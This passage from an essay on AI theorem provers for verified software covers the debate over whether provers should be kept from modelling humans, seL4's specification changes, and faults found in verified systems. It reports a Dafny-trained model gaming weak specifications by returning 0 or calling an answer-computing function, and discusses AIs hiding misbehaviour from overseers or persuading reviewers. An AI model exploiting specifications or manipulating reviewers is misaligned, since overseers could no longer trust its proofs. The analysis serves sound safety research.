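The AI provers that did well on seL4, Iris and xv6 all run on language models trained on large amounts of human writing. A model that learns to continue human writing also learns something about the people who write it. A restricted prover would have to work without this knowledge, so it matters how dangerous the knowledge is and how much it helps with proofs.

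### Why Kumar and Garrabrant wanted AI without human models

In 2019, Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, wrote about systems far more capable than any prover. They imagine an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. When its developers test it on invented cities, its designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments. But the developers can rely only on their own judgement, so if the AI has learned what people approve of, it may have found a bad design that looks good to them.

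This could matter a lot. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one design in ten is good and every good design looks good. If the AI knows only about transport, perhaps 5% of its bad designs happen to look good, so about 69% of the designs that look good are good (0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05)). If the AI knows what impresses people, perhaps half of its bad designs look good, and that share falls to 18%.

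Proofs are unusual because a proof checker judges them, and it rejects nearly all invalid proofs however much the prover knows about people. If a prover outputs only a proof, this argument gives little reason to restrict its knowledge of people. A faulty checker might accept a bad proof, but finding the fault takes knowledge of programs, so the restriction would not help there either. The argument does apply fully to anything the prover writes for people to read, such as an explanation or a suggestion.

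Kumar and Garrabrant's second argument concerns bugs in the AI itself. If a mistake gives an AI the wrong goal, they would rather the goal be about something abstract, like solving puzzles, than about human preferences. An AI can also hide misbehavior more easily if it can predict what mistakes people will make and what they will overlook. This argument does apply to provers, especially to agents that can run commands on a developer's machine.

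They did not regard their case as decisive. They could not say how an AI that proves theorems would lead to a better future, since someone still has to turn vague wishes into precise tasks. Even an abstract puzzle reveals a little about its designer. Explicit specifications usually leave out things people care about, and imitating human thinking may be the best method for some tasks.

### What Shah thinks would be lost

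Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who later joined DeepMind, replied that an AI without a model of people would lose a lot of performance. He reasoned that people want only a few of the very large set of behaviours possible for an AI. Each bit of information about what they want halves the set, so 20 bits reduce it to about a millionth of its size. An AI that can obtain and interpret many such bits understands people well, and one that can't will be less useful.

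Shah allowed one possible exception, for tools that work from formal specifications, though he still expected a limit on their usefulness. The proposed division of labour fits this exception well, because people put the information about what they want into the specification and the prover needs only the formal text. The prover's usefulness is still limited to what people manage to state formally.

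His other objection is about oversight. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is a conversation that distinguishes feedback on an AI's results from feedback on how it reached them. Feedback on results can be almost independent of people, but feedback on reasoning gives the AI a good deal of information about whoever provides it. Shah said he had not appreciated this before. He guessed that feedback on reasoning might give a physics AI ten times as much information about people, though he admitted making up the number.

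Shah still wanted that feedback, because an AI that nobody guides may learn to reason in ways nobody understands. Garrabrant agreed that this was a real risk but thought it was different in kind from the risk of manipulation, and he did not claim to know which was greater. His main reason for avoiding human models had changed since 2019. He now thought that people inspecting an AI could distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about people more easily than they could distinguish honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones.

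Under a 2020 proposal called STEM AI, developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use tools that examine its internal workings to check that it reasons about nothing else. Such a model might, however, build other models that do reason about the outside world. It also could not help make other AI systems safe, since that work involves people. A prover has less need to do that work, but developers would still need inspection tools that reliably detect reasoning about people.

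Shah thought this approach would be fairly safe for systems somewhat more capable than humans. He worried that a far more capable AI would seek resources, learn about the world to get them, and so learn about people. A coding agent with access to a project's files could learn about people much sooner, by reading the comments, discussions and change history. Developers would therefore have to restrict both the prover's training data and what it reads while it works.

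### What a prover needs and what it can pick up

The goal, the definitions and the checker's replies are all formal. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* includes a theorem about lookup_extra_caps, a function in the seL4 kernel that goes through a list and returns capabilities. The theorem states that each returned capability has a matching entry in the kernel's tables. AutoReal-Prover received the function's definition and an existing lemma about going through lists. Its proof unfolds the definition to expose the step that processes one item, then uses the lemma to extend the property from single items to the whole list. Isabelle accepted the proof, which does not depend on why the kernel's designers wanted the function or who might attack the kernel.

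But a prover working on a real project gets much more than this.

| What people leave in a project | How it may help a prover | Whether developers could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Names of functions and lemmas | They hint at which facts are relevant | Yes, a program could replace each name with a meaningless one throughout |
| Comments and design notes | They give the purpose of the code and the overall plan | Yes, since the checker ignores them |
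| The style of existing proofs | It suggests which tactics usually work | Only by removing the proofs, which are the best training material |
| A vague statement in English | The prover can guess which theorem the writer meant | Yes, if people write the theorem formally themselves |

Replacing the names would leave every theorem and proof valid, but it might make the proofs harder to find. The tree search on seL4, for example, could replace made-up lemma names with similar real ones only because people give related lemmas related names. *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (2026) cites a study by Ma and colleagues, who found that language models wrote measurably worse code on a benchmark after changes that preserved meaning, such as renaming variables. The loss might be smaller for a prover, since the checker rejects wrong guesses based on names.

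Lemma names are weak evidence about people. A prover could learn from them how kernel engineers abbreviate things, but not how to talk an engineer into accepting a weaker theorem. Garrabrant said in the conversation with Shah that he did not mean to count every statistical connection with people as a human model, and Shah proposed thinking of human modelling as a scale from 0 to 10. Names and proof style would be near the bottom. Developers who demanded a score of zero would have to discard seL4's existing proofs for very little extra safety.

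### What existing provers learned from

Symbolic tools don't need a model of people. Programmers write the search rules for SMT solvers and for the automatic provers that Sledgehammer calls, and neither needs natural-language text. But Sledgehammer alone proved only about half as many seL4 theorems as the tree search did, and it does not plan long proofs.

Among systems that learn, AlphaGeometry 2 comes closest to working without a model of people. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes it as a language model combined with a symbolic engine. The language model has Gemini's design, but its developers trained it from scratch on data generated by a program. After people translated the olympiad's geometry problem into formal language, the system solved it in 19 seconds. It proposed adding a point E to the diagram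 so that one angle became a right angle, which produced several pairs of similar triangles. It could solve 83% of the olympiad geometry problems of the previous 25 years, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

This is good evidence that a system can learn to make inventive steps without reading human prose. But geometry is a favourable subject because it has few objects and a fast symbolic engine can work out what follows from each new point. A kernel has thousands of definitions, and a proof about it may need an invariant that nobody has stated.

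AlphaProof, which solved three other problems at the same olympiad, is a better comparison because it writes proofs in Lean. Google DeepMind trained it as follows:

1. A version of Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into formal statements.
2. AlphaProof searched for a proof or a disproof of each statement.
3. Lean checked the result, and each verified proof strengthened AlphaProof's own language model, which then tried harder problems.

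In this loop AlphaProof gets its feedback from Lean, which checks only results, the kind of feedback Shah described as nearly independent of people. Gemini contains a great deal of information about people but passes on only formal statements, so AlphaProof could learn little about people from it. AlphaProof could have learned about people earlier, though, because its language model had already been through pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the announcement does not identify that text. The announcement therefore does not establish that AlphaProof meets the restriction.

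The same method would be harder to use for software. AlphaProof had a million ready-made problems and also generated variations of the contest problems. A prover for kernels could practise on variations of existing lemmas, but if a general model like Gemini turned English requirements into new theorems, a machine would be writing specifications.

*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) describes a prover that was pre-trained only on the source text of mathematics papers, about 6 billion tokens, and then trained on formal proofs. This is an intermediate case because the papers are human writing, with introductions and remarks about what the writers find interesting, but contain little about how people behave.

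AutoReal-Prover clearly does not meet the restriction. Its developers began with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a general model for writing code, and trained it on about 200,000 steps from seL4 proofs, each with an English explanation that the base model had written.

| Prover | What it learned from | Does it meet the restriction? |
|---|---|---|
| SMT solvers and the provers Sledgehammer calls | No natural-language text | Yes |
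| AlphaGeometry 2 | Synthetic geometry data | Apparently, but it proves only geometry |
| HyperTree Proof Search | Mathematics papers, then formal proofs | Nearly |
| AlphaProof | Unspecified pre-training, then formal problems checked by Lean | Unknown |
| AutoReal-Prover | General code model, then seL4 proofs with English explanations | No |
| Coding agents such as Claude Code | Very large amounts of general text, and people's ratings | No |

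SMT solvers have helped to verify systems such as Ironclad, but people had to write the invariants and other hints the solvers needed. Neither of the two learning systems that meet or nearly meet the restriction has verified anything like a kernel. The learning systems with the strongest results on large software are in the bottom row.

### What the restriction might cost

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that directly measures how much proving ability a model loses when text about people is filtered out of its pre-training data. Such an experiment would compare two modern provers of the same size, one trained with that text and one without, on software proofs that neither had seen. The available evidence comes from smaller, older models, most of which worked on mathematics.

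The most encouraging result is from *HyperTree Proof Search*. Pre-training on mathematics papers gave its prover large gains, but adding GitHub code, questions from a mathematics forum or general web pages made the pre-training less effective. *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (2021) similarly found that pre-training on mathematical web text was substantially better than starting from a general English mix.

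In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020), the models that learned from mathematical web pages had first read 260 billion tokens of general web text, followed by 16 billion of mathematics. Their results therefore show the effect of adding mathematics, but not of removing the general text. The paper suggests that pre-training helps mainly because the model develops features relevant to formal reasoning. If that is right, a restricted prover would still need to learn those features, but code and mathematics may be enough.

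Some pre-training seems necessary. In *NaturalProofs* (2021), researchers trained models to find the theorems and definitions relevant to a mathematical statement written in English. Neither training from scratch nor language pre-training alone worked. The task requires reading English, so the result overstates how much a formal prover would lose without pre-training.

AutoReal's experiments don't show how useful its English explanations are. Training clearly helped, since the base model proved only six of the 105 theorems about invariants, far fewer than the trained model, even when given the relevant definitions and lemmas. But the published comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same proof steps without explanations, which is what a restricted prover would resemble. The trained model also proved 243 of 451 theorems in three cryptography-related projects by other people, so it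 had evidently learned more than the habits of seL4's developers, unless the base model had already seen those projects.

These small studies probably underestimate the loss for an agent that manages a whole verification project. Kaashoek and Zeldovich directed their agents on xv6 with long instructions in English. A restricted prover would follow such instructions badly or not at all, so the two researchers would have had to write their plan as formal intermediate statements. If they could not, they would have had to find many of the invariants themselves, which is the work that dominated seL4's first refinement proof. The restriction might therefore add human labour even if the prover's score on individual lemmas barely fell.

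Developers would also have to pay for pre-training. AutoReal's developers and the tree search team took a free general model and trained it further, and nobody offers an equivalent model trained without human text. Pre-training a small prover might be affordable, since 6 billion tokens of mathematics is little by current standards, but matching the agents that verified xv6 would be much more expensive.

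### Explanations and negotiation

AutoReal-Prover explains its steps so that people can inspect and repair its proofs. Its developers found that when a proof fails, the explanations can help people see where it went wrong. The model learned to imitate explanations written by another copy of its base model. No person rated those explanations, so training did not directly reward the model for satisfying a reader.

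That would change if its developers asked reviewers which explanations they found most convincing and trained the model on the answers. The model would then improve by predicting reviewers' judgments, which the restriction is supposed to prevent. The checker could not correct this, because it doesn't check explanations. AutoReal-Prover's wrong explanations all accompanied valid proofs. Those errors were careless and easy to spot, but a model trained to convince reviewers would learn to make errors that they miss.

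Kumar and Garrabrant point out that some pressure remains even without such training. Developers who reject a system when its output looks odd, and keep adjusting it until the output looks right, are selecting for systems that satisfy them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this effect weaker because these adjustments are far less frequent than those within a training run.

A separate, general model could still provide explanations by reading the finished proof. The restricted prover would never see how people reacted to them. The general model might mislead its readers, but it could not change the theorem or the proof.

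Negotiating over the specification is harder to do without a model of people. Suppose someone writing the sorting specification requires the output to have the same length as the input, contain only values from the input and, by mistake, be in strictly increasing order. No program can meet these requirements for the input [1, 1]. A restricted prover could return a formal disproof, much as AlphaProof looks for disproofs as well as proofs. People can trust the disproof for the same reason they trust a proof.

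The disproof doesn't show how to repair the specification. The author may have meant to allow equal neighbours, or may have wanted duplicates removed, in which case the condition on length is wrong. Choosing between these requires guessing what the author wanted, and a prover rewarded for proposing repairs that authors accept would learn to do this. It would also learn which weakened theorems authors let through. A restricted prover would have to return the input [1, 1] with its disproof and leave the repair to people.

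## How proving changes the specification

The seL4 kernel's abstract specification needed about 300 changes during the first refinement proof, or one for every 16 lines, and its executable specification needed about 200. Klein and colleagues attribute about half of these changes to bugs in the kernel's algorithms or design. They made the rest to simplify the proof.

### Changes during the correctness proof

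The seL4 team started from a Haskell prototype and worked up to the abstract specification and down to the C code, rather than freezing a specification before the proof. Andronick, Jeffery and colleagues call this process "middle-out" in *Large-scale formal verification in practice*. The verifiers began the abstract specification only once the prototype was stable, according to Klein (2012), in *L4.verified 3 years later*. They first proved a limited kernel, without interrupts and with a single address space, while the kernel developers finished the design.

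The first refinement still exposed many design bugs. Some operations did not check input from user programs, some broke an invariant halfway through, and some relied on conditions that were not always true. A surprising number were simple typos, even though the team had tested the prototype fairly well. Many, including some with trivial causes, could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure.

A stuck refinement proof shows only that two descriptions do not match. Suppose the kernel rejects a certain request in the abstract specification but carries it out in the executable one. Either specification could be wrong, and people who know what the kernel is for have to decide which one to change.

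The verifiers wanted to rearrange parts of the kernel to make them easier to prove correct, and they asked the kernel developers how each change would affect the kernel's speed. Klein and colleagues say they could not have finished in the available time without the freedom to make such changes.

By the time the second refinement began, student projects and work on a version for Intel processors had uncovered 16 defects in the C code. The proof uncovered another 144, and the team made 54 other changes to the code to make the proof easier. None of the defects was a flaw in an algorithm, because the C programmers had followed a design that the first refinement had already checked. In one case, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was active, but one line compared the returned value with zero.

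The C proof also led to 78 changes in the two specifications, of which 44 made proving easier. The other 34 added limits of the implementation that users ought to know about, such as the largest identifier that an address space can have. The earlier specification used mathematical numbers, which have no upper limit, so it allowed identifiers too large for the field that stores them in the C program.

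### Why a specification with open choices cannot guarantee secrecy

The team had deliberately left some choices open in the abstract specification, such as which thread runs next. With these choices open, it could prove integrity but not confidentiality. Klein and colleagues use a small example to explain why.

Suppose that information may flow from partition P1 to partition P2 but not back. P1 owns a variable v1, P2 owns a secret variable v2, and the specification says only that the system sets v1 to 0 or 1. A programmer implements it like this:

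`if (v2) v1 = 0; else v1 = 1;`

| Secret v2 | Values the specification allows for v1 | Value the program gives v1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 |

The program always gives v1 a value that the specification allows, so it is a correct refinement. But P1 can read v1 and work out v2.

The specification alone seems secure because it allows the same two values whatever the secret is, but refinement lets the program use the secret to choose between them. Integrity does not have this problem because it concerns one run at a time. If the policy permits a change to v1 whether the result is 0 or 1, it also permits the change when the program picks 0. Confidentiality compares two runs, so a program can violate it by making choices that the specification allows in each run but that depend on the secret.

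The team therefore used a definition of confidentiality that carries over from a specification to every program that refines it. The specification in the example fails under this definition. From the same state, one run can end with v1 = 0 and another with v1 = 1, so what P1 may observe does not determine P1's view after the step. If the specification required setting v1 to 0, it would pass, and the leaky program would no longer refine it.

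This definition also rejects specifications whose actual implementation is safe. A program that always sets v1 to 0 leaks nothing, but nobody could prove this from a specification that allows either value. The seL4 team's failure to prove confidentiality for its abstract specification was not evidence of a leak in the C code.

### Removing the open choices from seL4

Matichuk and Murray's *Extensible Specifications for Automatic Re-Use of Specifications and Proofs* identifies three main places where the abstract specification left choices open: which thread runs next, the order in which the kernel deletes capabilities when a program revokes them, and the order in which it hands out the hardware's identifiers for address spaces. A malicious scheduler that looked at a secret before choosing a thread would have met the specification.

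The team could have written a second abstract specification without open choices, but about 98% of it would have repeated the first, and they would have had to maintain both. The first was still worth keeping because integrity and the invariants were easier to prove about it and would survive later changes to the scheduler.

Matichuk and Murray instead put placeholders where the choices were. Their example is a function that hands out an unused identifier. If 3, 5 and 8 are free, the original specification allows any of them. If the placeholder is filled by a rule that takes the first entry from the list [5, 3, 8], the function must return 5. If a rule proposes 4, which is not free, a guard makes the specification ignore it and allow 3, 5 or 8 again. Whatever rule fills the placeholder, the function therefore returns an identifier that was free and then marks it as taken, so people have to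 prove this theorem only once.

They altered about 2% of the abstract specification in this way before dealing with the scheduler. They changed only about 1,000 lines to adapt the 65,000 lines of existing proof about the specification.

The whole job was much larger than these figures suggest. Making the specification deterministic and repairing the correctness proofs took 18.5 person-months, more than four times the effort of writing the abstract specification. An AI prover could take over the repairs, but Klein and colleagues do not say how much of the effort went into them and how much into deciding what to change.

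The team also had to change the scheduler, because seL4's original one let activity in one partition affect when another ran. They replaced it with a fixed timetable for the partitions, and kept priorities for choosing between threads in the same partition. Changing the code, the specifications and the correctness proof for this took 1.8 person-months. Including the work on determinism, 20.3 of the 40.7 person-months of work on confidentiality, or half, went into changing the kernel and its specification and repairing earlier proofs so that the team could prove the theorem.

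One change affected only the model. Some long system calls pause at several points to check whether an interrupt has arrived, and the number of checks depends on the caller's data. The model counted these checks, so another partition that could read the count after each step would learn something about the caller. In reality, another partition can observe the count only when it next runs, after the next timer tick. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) therefore merged everything a partition does between two ticks into one step in the confidentiality proof, which removed the apparent leak.

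They had a good reason to do this, but the same kind of edit could hide a real leak. If another partition could observe the system in the middle of the merged step, the theorem would still be provable but misleading. A proof checker would accept the theorem either way, so a reviewer has to know how the hardware and scheduler work to see the difference.

### Channels that surprised the experts

The confidentiality proof also uncovered ways to pass information that, according to Klein and colleagues, at first surprised even people who had worked with seL4 for years. One involved deletion. seL4 destroys an object when the last capability to it is deleted, so if partitions A and B share an object and A deletes its capability, whether the object is destroyed depends on whether B still has one.

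Interrupts were another problem because seL4 does not isolate them between partitions. The team had expected some other channels from the start, such as the old scheduler and endpoints where a sender waits for the receiver.

The team chose to add assumptions about interrupts and shared objects to the theorem rather than rewrite the kernel's interrupt handling. It then had to prove that these assumptions were enough to close the channels.

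Attempting a proof revealed facts about the kernel that its specifiers did not know, which is the most encouraging result for the proposed division of labour. But the team that wrote the specification could not have listed all its assumptions in advance, so people would have to keep working on the threat model while the machine attempted the proof.

### The cost of later changes

The specification kept changing after the first proof. Klein and colleagues give these costs for various kinds of change:

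| Change | Size | Design and coding | Verifying the kernel again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | A few lines or functions | About 1 day | 2–3 days |
| A new system call that bundles a fixed sequence of existing calls | Small | 1 day | Less than a week |
| Interrupts, ARM page tables and address spaces | Changed 12% of the Haskell code and added 37% | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
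| Reply capabilities | Under 5% of the code | Not given | About 1 person-year |

The new features in the third row required only minor adjustments to old invariants, but they added many new ones that every kernel operation had to preserve. Verifying the features took about 32% as much time as the team had already spent on verification. Reply capabilities took about five times as much time per percentage point of code, because they made some of the old invariants false.

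An AI prover would help most with labor-intensive changes like these. Someone would still have to specify the feature, taking into account everything the existing specification guarantees. seL4's kernel developers tested new features in an experimental version and merged them into the main one only after talking to the verifiers. If proofs took little work, developers would have one less reason for that caution and might change the specification more often.

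Software is often changed to fix implementation bugs, but Klein and colleagues say this reason disappears once a kernel is verified. The remaining changes are mostly optimisations and new features, and new features alter the specification.

Work on the structure of seL4's specification continues. In his seL4 Summit talk *Splitting the seL4 Specification*, Sewell (2025) described a project to split the specification's steps into smaller ones and said he didn't know when it would be finished. Another talk, *Adapting to demand seL4 proofs and proof engineering practice*, explains that the Haskell prototype now serves mainly to generate the executable specification, and that verifiers still spend time on the prototype's quirks. The speaker wants to get rid of it eventually.

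### What a failed proof means

Klein's flow chart of the project has separate decision points for bugs in the specification, the design and the code, and each leads to different work. The security proofs added further possibilities.

| What was wrong | Example from seL4 | What the team changed |
|---|---|---|
| The code | A comparison with the wrong "no interrupt" value | The C code |
| The design | Missing checks on data from user programs | The Haskell prototype |
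| The specification promised too much | No maximum size for address-space identifiers | The specification |
| The specification left too much open | Any runnable thread could run next | The specification and the scheduler |
| An assumption was missing | Deleting a shared object could send a signal | The conditions of the theorem |
| The model gave an attacker too much information | The running count of interrupt checks | The steps in the model |

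A proof attempt may also fail because the prover has not found the proof yet. A machine can rule this out by proving the statement false, but it cannot then choose the right row of the table from the formal text alone. For example, the team could have dealt with deletion by changing the kernel instead of adding an assumption. Either repair could have led to a valid proof, and the choice depended on speed, cost and what users of a high-security system would accept.

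### How much reviewing people would have to do

In the proposed division, people would have to read and approve every change to the abstract specification. If, for illustration, each of the 300 changes from the first refinement took one person one day to review, the reviews would take 300 working days, or 16.4 person-months at 220 working days a year. That is about four times the four person-months it took to write the specification. To bring the total down to four person-months, each review would have to take less than two hours.

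It is unclear how these figures fit together. The four person-months are a rough estimate, and Klein and colleagues don't say whether it includes revisions. If it does, the average change took much less than a day, which is plausible for typos. If it doesn't, the revisions are probably part of the eight person-years recorded for the first refinement, which would mean that some specification work was counted as proving.

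Spending a day reviewing each change would noticeably weaken the economic case for verification. By an earlier estimate, a verified kernel would take 2.7 person-years of human work if a machine did all the proving, compared with 2.2 for an unverified kernel. Adding 1.4 person-years of review brings the total to 4.1, which is nearly twice the work of the unverified kernel instead of about a quarter more.

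An AI prover could also require fewer changes. Half of the 300 seL4 changes were for convenience, which made sense because the proofs took so much work. A machine that can easily produce long, ugly proofs has less need for them. The agents that verified xv6 wrote 240 lines of proof for each line of code, so it probably mattered less to them whether the kernel was easy to verify. Without any convenience changes, reviewing the remaining 150 at a day each would take about eight person-months, which is still twice the time spent writing the specification.

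### What a restricted prover could send back

The seL4 verifiers could argue with the kernel developers in person. A restricted prover can't, because the restriction is meant to keep people from receiving arguments written by a machine that is good at persuading them. But much of what people need to know about a failed proof can be stated formally, so that a program can check it.

A counterexample is the simplest. For a confidentiality theorem, it consists of two runs. For the shared object, both runs would start from states that look the same to A and differ only in whether B holds a capability to the object. A deletes its own capability in both, and afterwards A's view differs between the two runs. Someone who knows seL4 could see the problem from this pair without explanation. Engineers could also replay it, since the seL4 developers could run their Haskell prototype on a hardware simulator.

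The counterexample has to start from a state that the system can reach. Otherwise it may only mean that the prover has not yet found an invariant, which is the prover's job. The prover should therefore include the steps that lead from startup to that state. For a large kernel this sequence may be long, and nobody has shown that current provers can reliably find one.

A prover could also return the weakest missing assumption, which excludes the fewest cases while still making the theorem true. For example, a piece of code might divide x by y if x is smaller and y by x otherwise. Assuming that both numbers are positive prevents division by zero, but it also rules out many harmless inputs. The weakest assumption excludes only the inputs where y is 0 and x is negative, and those where x is 0 and y is 0 or negative. A program can calculate this assumption for a few lines of code without loops.

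For a whole kernel the idea needs a restriction, because the weakest assumption that makes a theorem true is the theorem itself. People would have to specify in advance what assumptions may refer to, for example only the access policy and the state at startup. The seL4 assumptions about deletion and interrupts both have this form. The prover should also supply an example of a working system that meets the assumption, since the theorem would be worthless if no useful system could meet it.

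When the prover wants to change the specification for its own convenience, it could send a list of the changes with proofs that they are harmless. If a proof shows that the old and new versions of an operation allow exactly the same behaviour, nobody needs to study the difference. The placeholders in seL4's specification work similarly, because theorems proved about the general version hold automatically for every version that fills them in.

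However, a change is "harmless" only with respect to particular properties. The program that leaks v2 is a correct refinement of its specification, so a prover could truthfully report that replacing the specification with the program preserves integrity, even though it destroys secrecy. People therefore have to list the properties that matter before the machine sorts the changes, and any property they forget is unprotected. Speed would need separate measurements, because seL4's refinement proofs don't cover it.

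This feedback could remove much of the routine reviewing, but it would not settle the choices the seL4 team faced. The team had to decide that drivers could work without interrupts, that partitions could know the timetable, and that the new scheduler was worth having. It also had to judge whether the merged steps in the model matched what programs can observe on a real processor. A prover could have worked out the consequences of each option and left the choice to the team.

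## Correct proofs of a wrong or incomplete specification

A proof attempt exposes a mistake in a specification only if the mistake conflicts with the code or with another theorem. The checker accepts the finished proof despite any other mistakes in the specification. Klein and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that seL4's correctness proof does not establish that the specified behaviour is the intended behaviour, or that nobody can bypass the kernel's protections by using system calls in unexpected ways.

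The seL4 team addresses the risk of a wrong specification in two ways. Its abstract specification is shorter and simpler than the code, so people have a better chance of understanding it. The team also proved three general properties of it: integrity, confidentiality and availability (no program can take resources from another without authorisation).

Short specifications help most in mathematics. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, points out that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is too long for most people to check, but the statement is short, so a person only has to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing. seL4's abstract specification is 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of the C code, and a reader could easily miss a mistake in it. The general properties therefore matter more for a kernel.

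Klein and colleagues also consider testing necessary, partly to confirm that the specification matches users' expectations. But tests rely on assumptions too, since engineers rarely run them on the machine where the software will be used. Even tests that cover every path through a kernel could miss a fault that appears only when the kernel writes particular wrong data to its memory tables.

Miranda calls a valid proof of the wrong statement worse than no proof at all. This is true if developers stop testing because they have a proof.

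### Where people have found faults

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that keep data consistent across several machines. They read the code and specifications, tested the systems for more than eight months, and found 16 bugs.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two partly verified cryptographic libraries from Cryspen. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, is in a public dispute with Cryspen about these reports.

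The third case is lean-zip, the version of the zlib compression library that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. A Claude agent ran lean-zip more than 105 million times. The tester had removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up.

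| Software | Faults in specifications or proofs | Faults in trusted tools or runtime | Faults in unverified code |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| lean-zip | 0 | 1 | 1 |

About two thirds of these faults were in code that nobody had verified. Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols, which are the hardest part of such systems. By comparison, a year of bug reports for four well-known unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs.

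The counts depend on how people searched. Fuzzing mainly finds crashes and memory errors, so a count of zero for lean-zip's specification is very weak evidence that the specification is correct. The researchers who read the specifications did find mistakes in them.

Fonseca and colleagues say that verifying the communication code would have prevented nearly half of the 11 bugs in unverified code. If an AI prover made this practical, fewer bugs would come from unverified code, and specification errors would make up a larger share of the remaining bugs. Each newly verified part would also need its own specification.

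### Mistakes in specifications

IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. A client that gets no answer sends its request again, so a server could add 1 to a counter twice and still meet the specification. IronFleet's server did recognise repeated requests, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled that feature by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and had not understood the guarantee to cover exactly-once execution, and they added a comment to the code saying so. Whether this was a bug depends on what users expected, which a proof cannot establish.

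The other, simpler specification fault was in a test program for Chapar. The program was supposed to check that anyone who could see a post announcing a photo could also see the photo. By mistake it checked the post again, so the check always succeeded.

libcrux had a mistake in its specification of ML-KEM, a standard method for two computers to agree on a secret key that should resist attack by quantum computers. Part of ML-KEM expands a compressed number x, which has d bits, by calculating 3329x/2<sup>d</sup> and rounding to the nearest whole number. A program can round a division this way by adding half the divisor first and then discarding the remainder. The divisor here is 2<sup>d</sup>, so the program should add 2<sup>d−1</sup>. According to Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), the specification added 1664, which is the right number for compression,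 where the divisor is 3329.

For d = 1 and x = 0, the correct result is (0 + 1)/2, which rounds down to 0. The specification gave (0 + 1664)/2 = 832. Anyone can check this arithmetic, whatever the dispute between the companies. Symbolic Software overstates the error when it says that the two formulas disagree on every input. They disagree on every input for d = 1, 4, 5 and 10, but for d = 11 they agree on about two thirds of inputs.

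The code was correct. The mismatch went unnoticed because the build system accepted the module containing the relevant proof without checking it. Symbolic Software found a false lemma in another module that the build system skipped by default. Under this lemma, certain 12-bit numbers would always fit in one bit. Someone had apparently copied it from a similar lemma and forgotten to change the number.

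On the day Symbolic Software published these findings, Cryspen's Bhargavan (2026) wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code, though he stressed that much of the library was unverified. He also reported on HACL*, an older cryptographic library with 245,000 lines of verified source code. In nine years of use, its developers twice found bugs in the high-level specifications. Users more often found bugs in the about 1,800 lines of unverified C that connect the library to particular machines. Specification mistakes therefore seem uncommon in well-tested expert work, but they do happen.

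### Faults in tools and unverified code

A verified program can also fail because its proof relies on something faulty. IronFleet's build tool searched the verifier's output for a message about errors and stopped reading when it found one. If the automatic prover had crashed, that message showed no errors and the crash appeared further down, so the tool reported success. One of the other bugs made the prover crash.

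The agent fuzzing lean-zip found that Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses, could reserve far too little memory when a program asked for an enormous amount. The size calculation exceeded the largest number the machine could hold and wrapped round to a small one. A malicious 156-byte file could trigger this. Lean (2026) fixed the fault in version 4.29.1. The agent also crashed lean-zip's archive reader, which had no theorems, but it found no memory errors in the verified code.

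Most of the 11 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in unverified code came from wrong beliefs about networks and disks. Verdi crashed when a client's request arrived in pieces, because its code relied on requests arriving whole. One of the faults that Kobeissi lists caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. In the proposed division of labour, these faults are gaps in the threat model or the trusted assumptions. People have to know that requests can arrive in pieces before they can ask a machine to prove anything about it.

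### When a machine writes the code as well

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the lack of protocol bugs to redundancy. A verified component can misbehave only if a programmer makes a mistake and a gap in the specification or the tools keeps it from being caught. IronFleet's specification had a gap concerning repeated requests, but the programmers had handled them anyway. libcrux's specification was wrong, but its code used the right formula.

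This protection disappears if a machine writes the code from the specification alone. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes the specification in that case as "the only statement of what the program is for". A machine would have had no reason to make IronFleet's server recognise repeated requests, and leaving out that feature would have made the proof easier. Given libcrux's specification, a machine would have written code with the wrong formula and a valid proof that the code met the specification.

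In a hypothetical example, a specification omits five things users need. A programmer who understands the program's purpose might forget each one 2% of the time, for an average of 0.1 faults. A machine working from the specification alone would meet those needs only by luck, so its program could have as many as five faults.

Training can make AI provers more likely to exploit a wrong or incomplete specification. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a language model learned to write Dafny programs and received the full reward whenever Dafny accepted one. The specification for a task about packing cowbells required only that the result be at least 0, and the model wrote a program that always returned 0. Another specification contained a function that calculated the answer, and the model simply called it.

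The model's average reward on new tasks rose from 0.02 to 0.58, but part of this gain came from specifications that required too little. The researchers then used another model to filter unfaithful, revealing or very easy tasks out of a larger collection, reducing it from 2,334 tasks to 1,149. A new training run on the remaining tasks reached a best average reward of 0.25. The comparison exaggerates the effect of weak specifications, since the filter also removed tasks that were merely easy.

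### How often verified code fails at its task

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in a system that uses Claude Opus 4.7 to turn an English task description into a specification, a program and a proof. They ran the verified programs on tests that the system had not seen.

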